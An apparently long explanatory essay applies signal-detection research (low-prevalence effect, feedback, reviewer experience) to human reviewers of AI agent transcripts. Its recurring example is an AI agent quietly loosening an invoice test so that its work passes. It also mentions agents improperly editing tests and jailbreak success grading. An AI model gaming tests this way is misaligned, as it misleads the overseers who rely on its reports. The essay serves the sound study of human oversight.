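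A reviewer who quits a transcript early might read the agent's closing message, skim the new code and move on. A reviewer with a strict criterion might pause at the loosened invoice test but decide that it is probably routine maintenance.

### Where should the line be?

A strict criterion isn't necessarily a mistake, because the best criterion depends on how common targets are and on the payoffs for each response. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, credit this idea to Green and Swets's 1966 work on signal detection.

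Suppose each transcript leaves a reviewer with some amount of suspicion, *x*. For sound transcripts, *x* follows a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. For transcripts that contain a failure, the curve has the same width but its center is at d′, the reviewer's sensitivity. To keep total costs as low as possible, the reviewer should flag a transcript whenever passing it has the higher expected cost:

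P(failure given x) × cost of a miss > P(sound given x) × cost of a false alarm

By Bayes' rule, this is the same as requiring that

(likelihood of x if there is a failure) ÷ (likelihood of x if the work is sound) > B

where B is the odds against a failure, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm and divided by the cost of a miss. For two bell curves of equal width, the ratio on the left is exp(d′x − d′²/2). Taking logarithms and solving for *x* gives the best cut-off:

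cut-off = d′/2 + ln(B)/d′

The first term is the point halfway between the two curves. The second is the criterion, which is zero when B is 1 and rises as failures become rarer or false alarms become more serious.

Take a reviewer with a d′ of 2, which is fairly good. The table gives the best cut-off in three situations.

| Transcripts with a failure | Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm | B | Best cut-off | Failures flagged | Sound work flagged |
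|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 84% | 16% |
| 2% | 1 | 49 | 2.95 | 17% | 0.2% |
| 2% | 49 | 1 | 1.00 | 84% | 16% |

When failures become rare and a miss is only as bad as a false alarm, the ideal reviewer goes from catching 84 percent of failures to catching 17 percent, despite telling good work from bad just as well as before. If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, that exactly offsets the odds of 49 to 1 against a failure, and the reviewer should go back to catching 84 percent.

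In 1,000 transcripts with 20 failures, the strict reviewer catches about 3 failures, wrongly flags one or two sound transcripts, and is right 98.2 percent of the time. Someone who passed every transcript without reading it would be right 98 percent of the time. The reviewer with the lower cut-off catches about 17 failures but also flags about 156 sound transcripts, so only about one flag in ten is correct and accuracy drops to 84 percent.

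An employer who ranked these two reviewers by accuracy would reward the strict one, whose reluctance to flag is ideal for accuracy. But that reluctance is bad for safety if a miss does 49 times as much harm as a false alarm. The strict reviewer's mistakes then do as much harm as about 810 false alarms, compared with about 310 for the other reviewer.

The lower cut-off still has drawbacks. Someone has to check 156 false alarms, and after nine wrong flags in a row they may not check the tenth very carefully. The employer also has to estimate how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, which is difficult when the failure is a two-line edit that may never hurt anyone.

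People seem to respond to what a target is worth, but not enough to cancel the effect of rarity. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes experiments in which people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the targets carried unequal rewards than when all the rewards were equal. When reward favoured one target and prevalence favoured another, prevalence had the stronger effect.

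### Rare kinds among common ones

Threats of any kind were scarce in Wolfe's low-prevalence bags. A reviewer of AI agents may instead see plenty of wrong facts and ignored instructions, but an edited test only once in a thousand transcripts. The closest match comes from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players inspect simulated X-rays of carry-on bags.

Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs, then at Duke University, analyzed millions of searches from the game. As Medical Xpress' *Screeners miss the really rare stuff* (2013) reports, players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, and 30 of these were "ultra-rare", each appearing in less than 0.15 percent of searches. Players found 27 percent of the ultra-rare items, but 92 percent of those that appeared in more than 1 percent of searches. Half of all searches contained something illegal, so boredom from long runs of safe bags doesn't explain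 the misses.

Mitroff and Biggs (2013), in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, report that detection closely followed the logarithm of an item's frequency (adjusted R² = 0.92). On a logarithmic curve, each halving of the frequency lowers detection by about the same number of percentage points, so there is no threshold at which rarity stops mattering. They see similar differences in rarity in medicine, where about 0.5 percent of screening mammograms show cancer but fewer than 0.05 percent show one particular warning sign, a distortion in the structure of the breast tissue.

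The gap between 27 and 92 percent probably exaggerates the effect of rarity. A player who has searched 1,000 bags will have encountered an ultra-rare item once or twice at most, so these items were unfamiliar as well as rare. The game's makers also chose which items would be rare, and they may have picked ones that are hard to see.

Becker and colleagues ran a more controlled version with Ts and Ls. One letter appeared in 40 percent of displays and the other in 10 percent, so half of all displays had a target. They randomly chose which letter would be rare for each person, and everybody knows both letters. People found 41.4 percent of the common targets and 36.8 percent of the rare ones. The difference is real but small, though a target that appears in 10 percent of displays is not ultra-rare.

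*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* did not find this effect. Experts and novices searched medical images for three kinds of lesion that differed in how often they appeared, and neither group missed the rarer kinds more. The researchers suggest that the task may have been too easy, since people made few errors of any sort. If so, rarity would increase misses most when the evidence is faint or ambiguous. A reviewer would probably notice a deleted customer database however rarely that happened, but might miss that a test now tolerates five cents of error.

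An AI developer therefore can't assume that reviewers who flag most failures would also catch a particular rare one. A team could find nearly all the factual errors in its queue but miss most of the rare edited tests, and its overall detection rate would still be high.

### From pictures to transcripts

None of these experiments involved reading. An experiment by Kosovicheva and colleagues is a little closer to AI reviewers' work, because participants judged events in real scenes and the target category was open-ended. Sixteen licensed drivers watched third-of-a-second dashcam clips and reported whether each contained a hazard, meaning anything that would require a driver to respond. Hazards included braking cars, pedestrians and animals, and the drivers knew that other kinds might appear.

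When half the clips had a hazard, the drivers missed 18.2 percent of the hazards. When only 4 percent did, they missed 39.7 percent, while their false alarms fell from 8.6 to 1.4 percent. They became less willing to report a hazard (their criterion rose from 0.24 to 0.99), but their ability to distinguish clips with hazards from clips without them (their sensitivity) did not change significantly. The clips were too short for the drivers to stop looking early, so quitting can't explain much of the increase in misses. The effect remained when a new group could correct their answers, which rules out accidental responses as the cause.

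Drivers in the high-prevalence session saw 220 hazards, against 20 in the low-prevalence session, so they could have improved through practice. To check this, Kosovicheva and colleagues looked at only the first 40 clips of the high-prevalence session, which held about 20 hazards. Drivers missed only 18.9 percent of them. They had seen about as many hazards as in the low-prevalence session, so the difference must have come from the rarity of hazards rather than unfamiliarity with them.

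With hazards in 4 percent of clips and a d′ of 2.53, the formula gives 1.26 as the best criterion for someone who cares only about accuracy. The drivers' criterion was 0.99, which is less strict. But if missing a hazard is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion falls to 0.35, and the drivers were much too strict.

Kosovicheva and colleagues also warned half of a new group of 32 drivers that people often miss rare events and that it was important to look for them. The whole group missed 56.9 percent of hazards when hazards appeared in 1 percent of clips, against 36.6 percent when they appeared in 10 percent, and the warning made no significant difference. Each driver saw only five hazards in the rarer condition, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected. Still, reminding reviewers to stay alert for reward hacking is unlikely to solve the problem alone. Short bursts of practice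 with many targets have worked better in the laboratory.

Reading a transcript differs from all of this in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller. A suitcase image takes seconds to search, but a log of several hundred lines takes much longer, so reviewers are presumably more tempted to stop early. The formula for the best cut-off treats sensitivity as fixed, but a reviewer who reads only the last page has less evidence than one who reads everything, and changing the cut-off can't make up for that. Reviewers also have to interpret what they find. A knife counts as a target wherever it is in the bag, but whether loosening a test was cheating depends on what the company asked for and why the test failed.

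Unlike X-rays, text is searchable, so a reviewer can list every transcript in which an agent changed a test file and read only those. If agents improperly edited tests in 1 in 1,000 transcripts overall but 1 in 5 on the list, these edits are no longer rare for the reviewer. This works only for failures that someone has already thought to search for.

The biggest obstacle to applying these results to people who judge AI transcripts may be that they often never learn whether they were right. The drivers in the main road experiment were told after every clip. When Kosovicheva and colleagues repeated the experiment with 16 new drivers and no feedback, the drivers missed 26.6 percent of hazards at low prevalence and 23.6 percent at high prevalence, a difference that could be due to chance. People who judge transcripts without feedback may therefore not become stricter about what they count as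 a failure as failures grow rare. In some tasks, people without feedback instead start counting more things as targets.

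## Does feedback make reviewers more lenient towards rare cases or stricter?

The low-prevalence effect makes people need more evidence before they flag something, so they miss more failures. But when clear targets become rare, people sometimes start to flag things they had earlier let pass. Which of these happens seems to depend largely on whether people find out if their answers were right.

### Purple dots become blue

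Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue, and the students got no feedback on their answers. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. For some students, that share then fell in steps to 6 percent. By the end, these students were calling dots blue that they had rejected at the start, while the judgments of students who saw a steady 50 percent did not change.

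Levari and colleagues use the term "prevalence-induced concept change" for the way a category widens when its clear members become rare. Students' category of blue widened even when the researchers warned them that blue dots would become less common or asked them to stay consistent. Offering $10 to the five most consistent students reduced the effect but didn't remove it. When blue dots became more common, the category shrank.

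The same thing happened with more complicated judgments. Forty-eight students looked at 800 computer-generated faces and decided whether each person was a threat. As threatening faces became rare, students began to see a threat in milder faces. In another experiment, 84 students played members of a research ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching. When clearly unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4 percent, students rejected ambiguous ones more often.

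The ethics experiment is the closest of these to reading AI transcripts, because the students read text and applied a standard that no instrument can measure. If reviewers behave the same way, the man who excused the loosened invoice test might call it cheating after a month of seeing nothing worse. His verdict would depend on what else he had been seeing, as with the shifting pain scale.

Concept change may not help reviewers recognize unfamiliar failures, though. The dots, faces and proposals all ranged from clear members of the category to clear non-members, and the items students began to include came from the middle of that range. A reviewer whose idea of test tampering widens will presumably count a five-cent tolerance as tampering long before they count thousands of agent posts on a dormant wiki. They could become stricter about borderline cases of a failure they know and still not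 recognize a new kind.

### Counting flags or counting mistakes

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, investigated why rare targets make people stricter in some experiments and looser in others. They had 51 people judge blue and purple dots, both with and without feedback after each answer, and in each condition the share of blue dots dropped from 50 to 10 percent. With feedback, people called fewer dots blue after the drop, as in the low-prevalence effect. Without it, they called more dots blue, as Levari's students had. Their ability to tell the colors apart hardly changed. Results were similar when 48 people sorted rounded shapes from bumpy ones.

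Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback keep track of how often they say "yes", while people with feedback keep track of their mistakes. Suppose a reviewer flags 84 percent of failures and 16 percent of sound work, and doesn't change when failures become rarer:

| In 1,000 transcripts | 500 failures | 100 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts flagged | 500 | 228 |
| Misses | 80 | 16 |
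| False alarms | 80 | 144 |

Without feedback, the reviewer sees only that they used to flag 500 transcripts and now flag 228. They may decide that they have become careless and start flagging more, which is a mistake because only the mix of transcripts has changed. With feedback, they see nine false alarms for every miss and start flagging less. That is sensible if a miss is no worse than a false alarm, but not if it is much worse.

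People who did the feedback condition first also tended to stay strict after the feedback stopped, and in the experiment with shapes, their category no longer widened. A reviewer who trains on a realistic mix, in which most transcripts are sound, and gets feedback on every answer could therefore stay strict in a job without feedback.

People can learn without feedback that targets are rare. The Boston radiologists who missed more cancers in the clinic already knew that few screening patients have cancer. Zylberberg, Wolpert and Shadlen (2018), in *Counterfactual Reasoning Underlies the Learning of Priors in Decision Making*, found that people judging the direction of moving dots could pick up which direction was more common without being told. This knowledge should make people stricter about rare targets even when they get no feedback.

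That makes one of Levari's results puzzling, because the students who were warned that blue dots were becoming less common still widened the category. Perhaps they needed to know how rare blue dots would be. Another explanation may be the kind of category. Anyone can verify that a letter is a T and not an L, but a dot halfway between blue and purple has no correct answer. Many judgments about AI, such as whether editing a test was cheating, fall between these two cases.

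### Twenty-nine publications on search

The July 2026 meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues tested whether feedback makes a similar difference when people search for a target among other objects. It covers 62 effects from 29 publications. Each effect compares a search in which a target appeared in 1 to 30 percent of trials with a search in which a target appeared in 40 to 60 percent.

| Measure | Average difference (g) | 95% confidence interval | Range expected in a new study |
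|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | −1.80 | −2.14 to −1.46 | −3.50 to −0.10 |
| Sensitivity | 0.13 | −0.11 to 0.37 | −0.66 to 0.92 |

Hedges' g gives the difference in standard deviations. The minus sign means the criterion was lower when targets were common, so people were 1.8 standard deviations stricter when targets were rare. If criteria follow a bell curve, about 96 percent of people searching for rare targets would be stricter than the average person searching for common ones. Sensitivity did not reliably change.

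Feedback after every trial increased the shift in criterion by 0.97 compared with no feedback, but this estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 0.08 to 1.86). It was one of two significant results among 24 regressions, and chance alone would produce about one. However, Caruso and colleagues had predicted the result, and it agrees with experiments that varied feedback directly. The other significant result linked larger gaps in prevalence to larger shifts. Professional experience and summary feedback after a block of trials made no reliable difference, though all six estimates for summary feedback came from one publication.

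Searchers without feedback must also have become stricter on average. If feedback added only 0.97 to a shift that averaged 1.80, the shift without feedback was probably at least 0.8. Removing feedback seems to weaken the low-prevalence effect in visual search, whereas it reversed the effect with the colored dots.

The average of 1.80 may be too high, because less precise studies, usually the smaller ones, reported larger shifts. Small studies with weak results may never have been published, and the meta-analysis included only published, peer-reviewed work in English. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the studies' designs are a more likely explanation for the pattern. They also could not get usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 effects that qualified. The direction of the shift seems reliable because many different tasks produced it, but its size is much less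 certain.

### Moles, blood cells and ID photos

Several experiments have asked people to judge realistic images one at a time, which is closer to reviewing than searching a cluttered picture is. In *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022), 803 users of a medical labeling app judged whether photographs showed melanoma (a skin cancer) or a harmless mole. With feedback, users were stricter about calling a photograph melanoma when 20 percent of the photographs showed it than when 50 percent did. Without feedback, their average criterion, a measure of this strictness, was 0.31 at 20 percent and 0.34 at 50 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

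Wolfe found no sign that medical training changed this pattern. However, only one of the 54 doctors was a dermatologist, and the doctors as a group recognized melanoma no better than people with no medical experience, so few of them were experts at this task.

*Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) provides a stronger comparison of experts and novices. Blast cells are abnormal white blood cells that often indicate leukemia. The study tested 25 novices and 21 professionals, most of them medical technologists. The professionals were correct 80 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the novices. When the share of blast cells fell from 50 to 20 percent, both groups became stricter with feedback, and neither changed significantly without it. The professionals shifted less than the novices, but even those who examined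 more than 1,000 blood samples a year shifted.

Among participants who began without feedback, the professionals were already strict, with a criterion of 0.37, while the novices started close to zero. The professionals may have picked up this habit at work, where blast cells are rare, although the researchers don't know how rare. An experienced transcript reviewer could likewise join a new team with a criterion that suited their old team.

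In *You shall not pass*, Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020) asked students whether the photograph on an ID card showed the same person as a second photograph. In their second experiment, 10, 50 or 90 percent of the pairs were mismatches. Feedback improved accuracy on whichever kind of pair was common and reduced it on the rare kind. Without feedback, the prevalence of mismatches did not significantly affect accuracy.

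When one of the photographs was a selfie at least a year older than the other, prevalence affected the criterion even without feedback, though it still had no significant effect on accuracy. Both experiments divided about 85 students among nine combinations of prevalence and feedback, so each group was very small.

People who judged moles, blood cells and faces without feedback mostly kept the same threshold. The widening that Levari found may depend on the category having no outside standard. If so, it should be more common when people judge whether an answer is "harmful" or "unhelpful" than when they check whether an agent deleted a file.

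### A perfect record with fifteen misses

In all of these feedback conditions, people could learn about their misses as well as their false alarms. Many jobs give feedback only on the cases people flag. As Weatherford and colleagues point out, a cashier who accepts a fake ID will probably never find out, but one who rejects a real ID may learn of the mistake when the customer produces another. Airport screeners can open a suspicious bag and see whether they were right, but they don't open bags that look safe, so a missed weapon usually goes undiscovered.

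Reviewers of AI transcripts may be in the same position. Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 transcripts, 20 of which contain an improperly edited test. An engineer investigates every transcript they flag, and nobody rechecks the ones they pass.

| | Reviewer D | Reviewer E |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts flagged | 5 | 40 |
| Flags that the engineer confirms | 5 (100%) | 16 (40%) |
| False alarms | 0 | 24 |
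| Failures passed without anyone knowing | 15 | 4 |

Reviewer D has a perfect record as far as anyone can tell, but she missed three quarters of the failures. Reviewer E caught 80 percent of them and was told 24 times that he was wrong. They can tell failures from sound work about equally well, with sensitivities of 2.6 and 2.8, so they differ almost entirely in how much evidence they demand before flagging a failure. E has a reason to become more like D every time the engineer rejects one of his flags, while D has no reason to change.

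A small audit might not expose the problem. If a supervisor rereads 50 of the 995 transcripts that D passed, there is a 46 percent chance that the sample will include none of the 15 failures, in which case D's record will look even better.

There is little laboratory evidence on this kind of feedback. Lyu and colleagues noted in 2021 that the effects of incomplete feedback were unknown. The nearest evidence may be a memory experiment by Han and Dobbins, which Wolfe describes. Han and Dobbins falsely told some people that their misses were correct, and those people became stricter about saying they recognized an item. They told others that their false alarms were correct, and those people became looser. A reviewer who takes silence to mean that a transcript was fine gets much the same false feedback as the first group.

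The psychologist Robin Hogarth called settings like this "wicked" learning environments. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) explains that feedback is missing or biased in a wicked environment, but accurate and reliable in a kind one. Hogarth's example of a person in a kind environment is a weather forecaster, who soon finds out whether it rained. D's environment is wicked because she learns only about the transcripts she flagged, so reading another 10,000 transcripts could make her more confident without making her any better.

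Complete feedback wouldn't necessarily improve her ability to spot failures either. In *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, 518 adults did a perceptual task, about half of them with feedback after each answer. The feedback reduced bias but had no effect on sensitivity. Reviewing may be different, because a reviewer who learns that a particular edit was cheating can apply that fact to other transcripts, while someone who learns that they misjudged a faint pattern may have nothing to remember for next time.

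### Learning that it never happens

Hidden misses can also distort a reviewer's sense of how common a failure is. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) reports that people tend to give rare events too much weight when they read a description of the risk, as in a medicine leaflet, and too little when they learn about it from experience. For example, people choosing between a certain loss of 1 point and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20 points tend to take the certain loss at first. After a few rounds in which they see the results, they come to prefer the gamble, in which they usually lose nothing.

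Reviewers underweight rare failures partly because, by chance, many never see one. If 1 transcript in 1,000 contains a certain failure, someone who reads 500 transcripts has a 61 percent chance of never encountering it. If they notice the failure only half the time, the chance that they never notice one rises to 78 percent. Researchers disagree about how much of the underweighting comes from small samples. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) argues that sampling error doesn't fully explain it.

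This suggests that a veteran could take a rare failure less seriously than a newcomer. Someone who has just read a briefing on reward hacking may look for it in every transcript, while a colleague who has read 5,000 transcripts without noticing any may have stopped looking. However, the experiments measured choices between gambles, not how serious either reviewer would consider an edited test once they saw it.

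### What AI reviewers hear back

None of these experiments involved people who judge AI, so predictions about AI raters have to rely on how their jobs appear to work. Preference raters are probably the most similar to Levari's students, because they often get no feedback after choosing an answer and many of their judgments have no outside standard. As models stop making gross mistakes, raters may start to treat smaller ones as failures. This would matter most when raters label single answers as harmful or acceptable, because a rater who only picks the better of two answers could become much more critical of both and still make the same choice.

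Some raters receive feedback, for instance when a labeling platform compares their answers with known ones. These raters should behave more like the people in the feedback conditions and become stricter about rare failures. Comparing raters with the majority could have a worse effect, because a rater who catches an invented fact that most others overlook will be told they were wrong.

Red-teamers see immediately how the model responded to an attack, but not whether they graded the response correctly. If nobody checks their grades, they are in something like the no-feedback condition. As models become harder to break, these red-teamers may start to count a partly helpful answer as a successful attack, where they once would have required full instructions. The attack success rate would then fall more slowly than the model improved. Red-teamers who have to convince the model's developers should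 be less willing to submit borderline reports, because the developers will challenge weak reports but won't see the attacks that go unreported.

Transcript reviewers probably get the most one-sided feedback when engineers investigate only flagged transcripts. Reviewers also know that most agents' work is sound, which could make them stricter about what they flag even without feedback. They will therefore probably miss a larger share of failures as failures become rarer, especially silent ones, because no later complaint will reveal the mistake.

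Feedback may be worse for people who oversee agents in real time. Someone who stops an agent unnecessarily finds out quickly, because the work is late and a colleague asks why. If they approve the loosened invoice test, the first sign of trouble may be a customer's complaint months later, and people may not connect it with the approval.

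## Does handling more cases make people better judges?

When reviewers disagree about a transcript, the decision often goes to whoever has read the most transcripts. That makes sense if handling more cases makes people better at judging them. The best-known evidence for this comes from surgery, where hospitals and surgeons that perform an operation more often tend to have lower patient death rates. Health researchers call this the volume-outcome relationship.

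In *Should operations be regionalized?* (1979), Harold Luft and colleagues compared death rates for 12 kinds of operation at 1,498 American hospitals. For open-heart surgery, coronary bypass, surgery on blood vessels and a common prostate operation, hospitals that did at least 200 a year had death rates 25 to 41 percent lower than hospitals that did fewer, after adjusting for differences between patients. For hip replacements, hospitals that did 50 to 100 a year did almost as well as those that did 200. Death rates for gallbladder removal were unrelated to how many a hospital did.

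In *Hospital volume and surgical mortality in the United States* (2002), Birkmeyer and colleagues studied 2.5 million operations of 14 kinds and found that the link between how many operations a hospital did and how many of its patients died also varied by kind of operation. After pancreatic surgery, 16.3 percent of patients died at the hospitals that did the fewest of these operations, compared with 3.8 percent at those that did the most. For surgery to clear a blocked artery in the neck, the figures were 1.7 and 1.5 percent.

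A 2003 follow-up on 474,108 patients, *Surgeon volume and operative mortality in the United States*, looked at individual surgeons. Patients of low-volume surgeons had higher odds of dying in all eight operations studied, by a factor of 1.24 for lung surgery and 3.61 for pancreatic surgery. The surgeon's own volume accounted for all of the hospital effect in one heart-valve operation but only 24 percent in lung surgery, so some of the benefit probably comes from the rest of the hospital.

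### Practice or reputation?

Surgeons may get better by operating more, or good surgeons may attract more patients, which researchers call selective referral. If selective referral explained the whole link between experience and skill, sending a mediocre surgeon twice as many patients would put more people at risk without making the surgeon any better.

Luft tested this in 1980 with a statistical method that tries to separate the effect of volume on results from the effect of results on volume. According to a literature review quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Does practice make perfect?*, good results seemed to raise volume more than volume improved results. Hughes and colleagues found strong effects in both directions in 1988.

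Closures and openings of cancer surgery departments in Sweden later allowed a better test. When a department closed, its patients went elsewhere, so other hospitals suddenly had more operations to do for reasons unrelated to their surgeons' skill. *Estimating returns to hospital volume* (Avdic, Lundborg and Vikström, 2019) used these changes to analyze more than 100,000 episodes of advanced cancer surgery. Higher volume substantially improved survival, and further analyses suggested that this was due to learning by doing. Practice therefore seems to help, though referral may still explain part of the gap between busy and quiet hospitals.

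An AI developer's records could be just as ambiguous. If team leaders send extra transcripts to the reviewers whose flags are usually confirmed, the busiest reviewers will be the most accurate even if nobody learns anything from the extra reading.

Surgery also differs from oversight because surgeons mainly practice performing a task, while reviewers judge work done by another person or system. A surgeon often learns within days whether an operation went badly. Deciding who needs an operation is more like reviewing, but death rates after surgery are a poor measure of how well surgeons make that decision.

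### What mammogram readers gain

Radiologists who screen for breast cancer are a closer match. They judge images, the cancers they look for are rare, and researchers can check cancer registries for tumors they missed. Diana Buist and colleagues studied 120 American radiologists who read 783,965 screening mammograms over five years. The Group Health Research Institute, where Buist worked, reported in 2011 that radiologists who read more mammograms raised fewer false alarms but caught about the same share of cancers.

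England's screening program shows a similar pattern. *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021) covers 759 readers and 6.1 million women. Readers who examined 2,000 cases a year recalled 5.8 percent of women for further tests, and those who examined 15,000 recalled 3.8 percent. Cancer detection hardly changed, at about 7.6 per 1,000 women. The paper also describes a study in Quebec, where busier radiologists were more accurate because they raised fewer false alarms. In a Norwegian study it describes, cancer detection was stable up to 10,000 readings a year and then tended to fall. A small Scottish study found no effect of volume.

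In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms, so differences between patients can't explain differences in their accuracy. The 21 who read mammograms routinely caught 85 percent of cancers and wrongly flagged 34 percent of healthy cases. The other seven caught 84 percent and wrongly flagged 44 percent. That the routine readers raised fewer false alarms without missing more cancers suggests they were better at telling the two apart, not that they used a stricter criterion. Their sensitivity (d′) was about 1.4, compared with 1.1 for the others.

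The English data provide weaker evidence on misses because they leave out cancers that came to light after screening. But two people read each mammogram, so the data do include cancers that the first reader missed and the second caught. These fell from 0.97 to 0.46 per 1,000 women as the first reader's volume rose from 2,000 to 15,000 a year. Busy readers may therefore miss fewer cancers, but the figure is hard to interpret because some second readers knew the first reader's opinion.

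Selective referral is possible here too, because hospitals may encourage their most accurate readers to take on more work. Busy readers also work in longer sessions, and there is some evidence that false alarms fall as a session goes on.

The number of cases radiologists read may matter less than what they do with them. Buist, Anderson and Smith (2014), in *Effect of Radiologists’ Diagnostic Work-up Volume on Interpretive Performance*, counted how often 96 radiologists did the follow-up examination on women they had recalled themselves. Doing the follow-up let radiologists see directly what came of their recalls. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published averages.

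| Own recalls followed up per year | Cancers caught | Healthy women recalled | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25 | 81.1% | 6.7% | 2.4 | 0.31 |
| 26–50 | 84.6% | 8.6% | 2.4 | 0.17 |
| More than 50 | 87.0% | 10.3% | 2.4 | 0.07 |

Buist and colleagues suggest that following up on the patients they recall may help radiologists improve. But the radiologists who did this most were no better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. They just needed less evidence to recall someone, which may still be useful.

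The cause could also run the other way, because a radiologist who recalls more women has more recalls to follow up. Cancer may also have been more common among the patients of these radiologists, who found 4.5 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, compared with 3.1 for the radiologists in the first row. The difference in hit rates is too small to explain all of that gap. Under the low-prevalence effect, people who see cancer more often should be readier to flag it.

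### Eight years of checking passports

In earlier experiments with students and ID cards, Dawn Weatherford found that feedback made people miss more rare mismatches. She later tested people who check IDs for a living. *When experience does not promote expertise* (Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson, 2021) reports three online experiments in which people judged whether each of 100 pairs of faces showed the same person. Mismatched pairs, the equivalent of an impostor with someone else's ID, made up 10, 50 or 90 percent of the total.

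The first experiment compared 24 professionals with 54 other people, using photographs and driver's licenses. Both groups accepted more impostors when impostors were rare. The professionals were not significantly better at telling matches from mismatches.

Weatherford and colleagues made the task more realistic in their second experiment, which tested 704 people. Participants watched a video of someone turning their head and compared it with a passport photograph taken at least six months earlier or later. The professionals were either bar staff (bouncers and bartenders) or people such as police officers, border agents and security guards. Bar staff were still subject to the low-prevalence effect, although the researchers expected them to have seen more fake IDs at work, which might have protected them. In one condition where impostors were rare, bar staff did worse than people with no professional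 experience.

In the third experiment, which had 1,462 participants, Weatherford and colleagues asked the professionals about their jobs. Among the 403 who currently checked IDs, the security staff had done so for an average of 8 years and spent about three and a half hours of each shift on it. The bar staff averaged 5 years and more than four hours a shift. Neither years of experience, minutes per shift, nor days of training predicted how many impostors a person accepted. People who used digital aids at work accepted about 12 percentage points more impostors than those who didn't. The researchers suggest that the aids may draw attention to whether a document is genuine and away from the face, but they didn't test this.

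Feedback did not make the professionals better at catching rare impostors. As in the earlier experiments, it shifted them further towards whichever answer was usually right.

The experiments have important limits. The professionals came from an online panel and reported their own occupations, and a wrong answer had no consequences. In the condition where impostors were rare, each person saw only ten. The task also left out watermarks and other signs of forgery, which experienced staff may be good at spotting. Weatherford and colleagues do cite an experiment in which passport officers outperformed novices, and they note that specialists who learn from mentors and compare faces at length also do better. Still, thousands of hours of checking IDs at a door don't seem to make someone good at noticing that a face doesn't match the photo.

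### Practice without answers

One likely reason is that people can't learn much from a case unless they find out whether they judged it correctly. A guard who unknowingly lets an impostor through will remember, if anything, a traveler who looked a bit different from their passport photograph. That memory becomes another example of how much people's faces change, which could make the guard more likely to accept the next impostor. Only 97 of the 403 professionals said they received feedback on their ID checks at work.

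The same thing could happen to a reviewer who reads the invoice agent's log and approves the loosened test. If nobody corrects her, she will believe that sound work sometimes includes a five-cent tolerance.

Only the women a radiologist recalls have further tests, so radiologists learn more about their false alarms than about their misses. This one-sided feedback might also explain why reading many mammograms seems to reduce false alarms more clearly than misses. The 2014 figures don't fit this explanation well, because the radiologists who followed up more of their own recalls saw more of their false alarms corrected but still raised more false alarms.

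### Learning to recognize machine-written text

People who use AI a lot can become very good at one kind of judgment, telling AI writing from human writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, asked nine people whether nonfiction articles were by a human or an AI. Five of them often used language models for writing or editing, and four used them for other tasks or not at all.

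In the first batch, 30 articles were human-written and 30 came from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The five heavy users caught 92.7 percent of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the human ones. The other four caught 56.7 percent and wrongly flagged about 52 percent. They were nearly guessing, but their average confidence was 4 out of 5. The heavy users then judged another 240 articles, some of which the researchers had disguised. A majority vote of the five was wrong about 1 of the 300 articles.

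Five people is a small group, and Russell and colleagues did not choose them at random. They noticed that one heavy user had done almost perfectly and recruited four more people with similar backgrounds. All four did about as well, which makes a fluke less likely. But people who edit and write for a living may have been unusually careful readers before they used ChatGPT.

Expertise in a subject doesn't seem to be enough to recognize AI writing about it. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a study in which 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57 percent of AI-written academic texts and 64 percent of human-written ones. In another, 45 psychologists and psychotherapists could not tell AI-written mental-health advice from expert advice. These people had presumably read a lot in their own fields, but much less writing that they knew came from an AI.

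The heavy users received no training or feedback in the experiment, but in their ordinary work they had probably seen hundreds or thousands of examples with the right answer attached, because someone who asks ChatGPT for a draft knows who wrote it. Their performance therefore doesn't prove that people can learn from volume alone. Guards, by contrast, aren't told when they have accepted an impostor.

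Their skill could also fail when the target changed. One of the five, whom Russell and colleagues call Annotator 3, did well until the articles came from o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model:

| Source of the AI articles | Caught by Annotator 3 | Average for the other four |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 94.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4o, then paraphrased | 93.3% | 95.0% |
| o1-pro | 16.7% | 95.0% |
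| o1-pro, instructed to avoid typical AI style | 0% | 92.5% |

Annotator 3 treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both often. The other four annotators maintained their accuracy, perhaps because they relied on different clues. Another annotator, who had never used Claude and relied heavily on typical AI vocabulary, caught 80 percent of Claude's articles but wrongly flagged 30 percent of the human ones in that batch. Three others who had never used Claude did not have this problem. Skill at spotting one kind of AI output can therefore transfer to another, but not reliably, even for experienced judges.

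AI systems have also improved at this task. In early 2025, GPT-4o caught only 3 percent of the articles in the table's last row, even with a guide based on the human experts' clues. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) reports that newer models can identify a text's human or AI author from a single sample. It is unclear whether people who learned on older models could still do as well on text from the latest ones.

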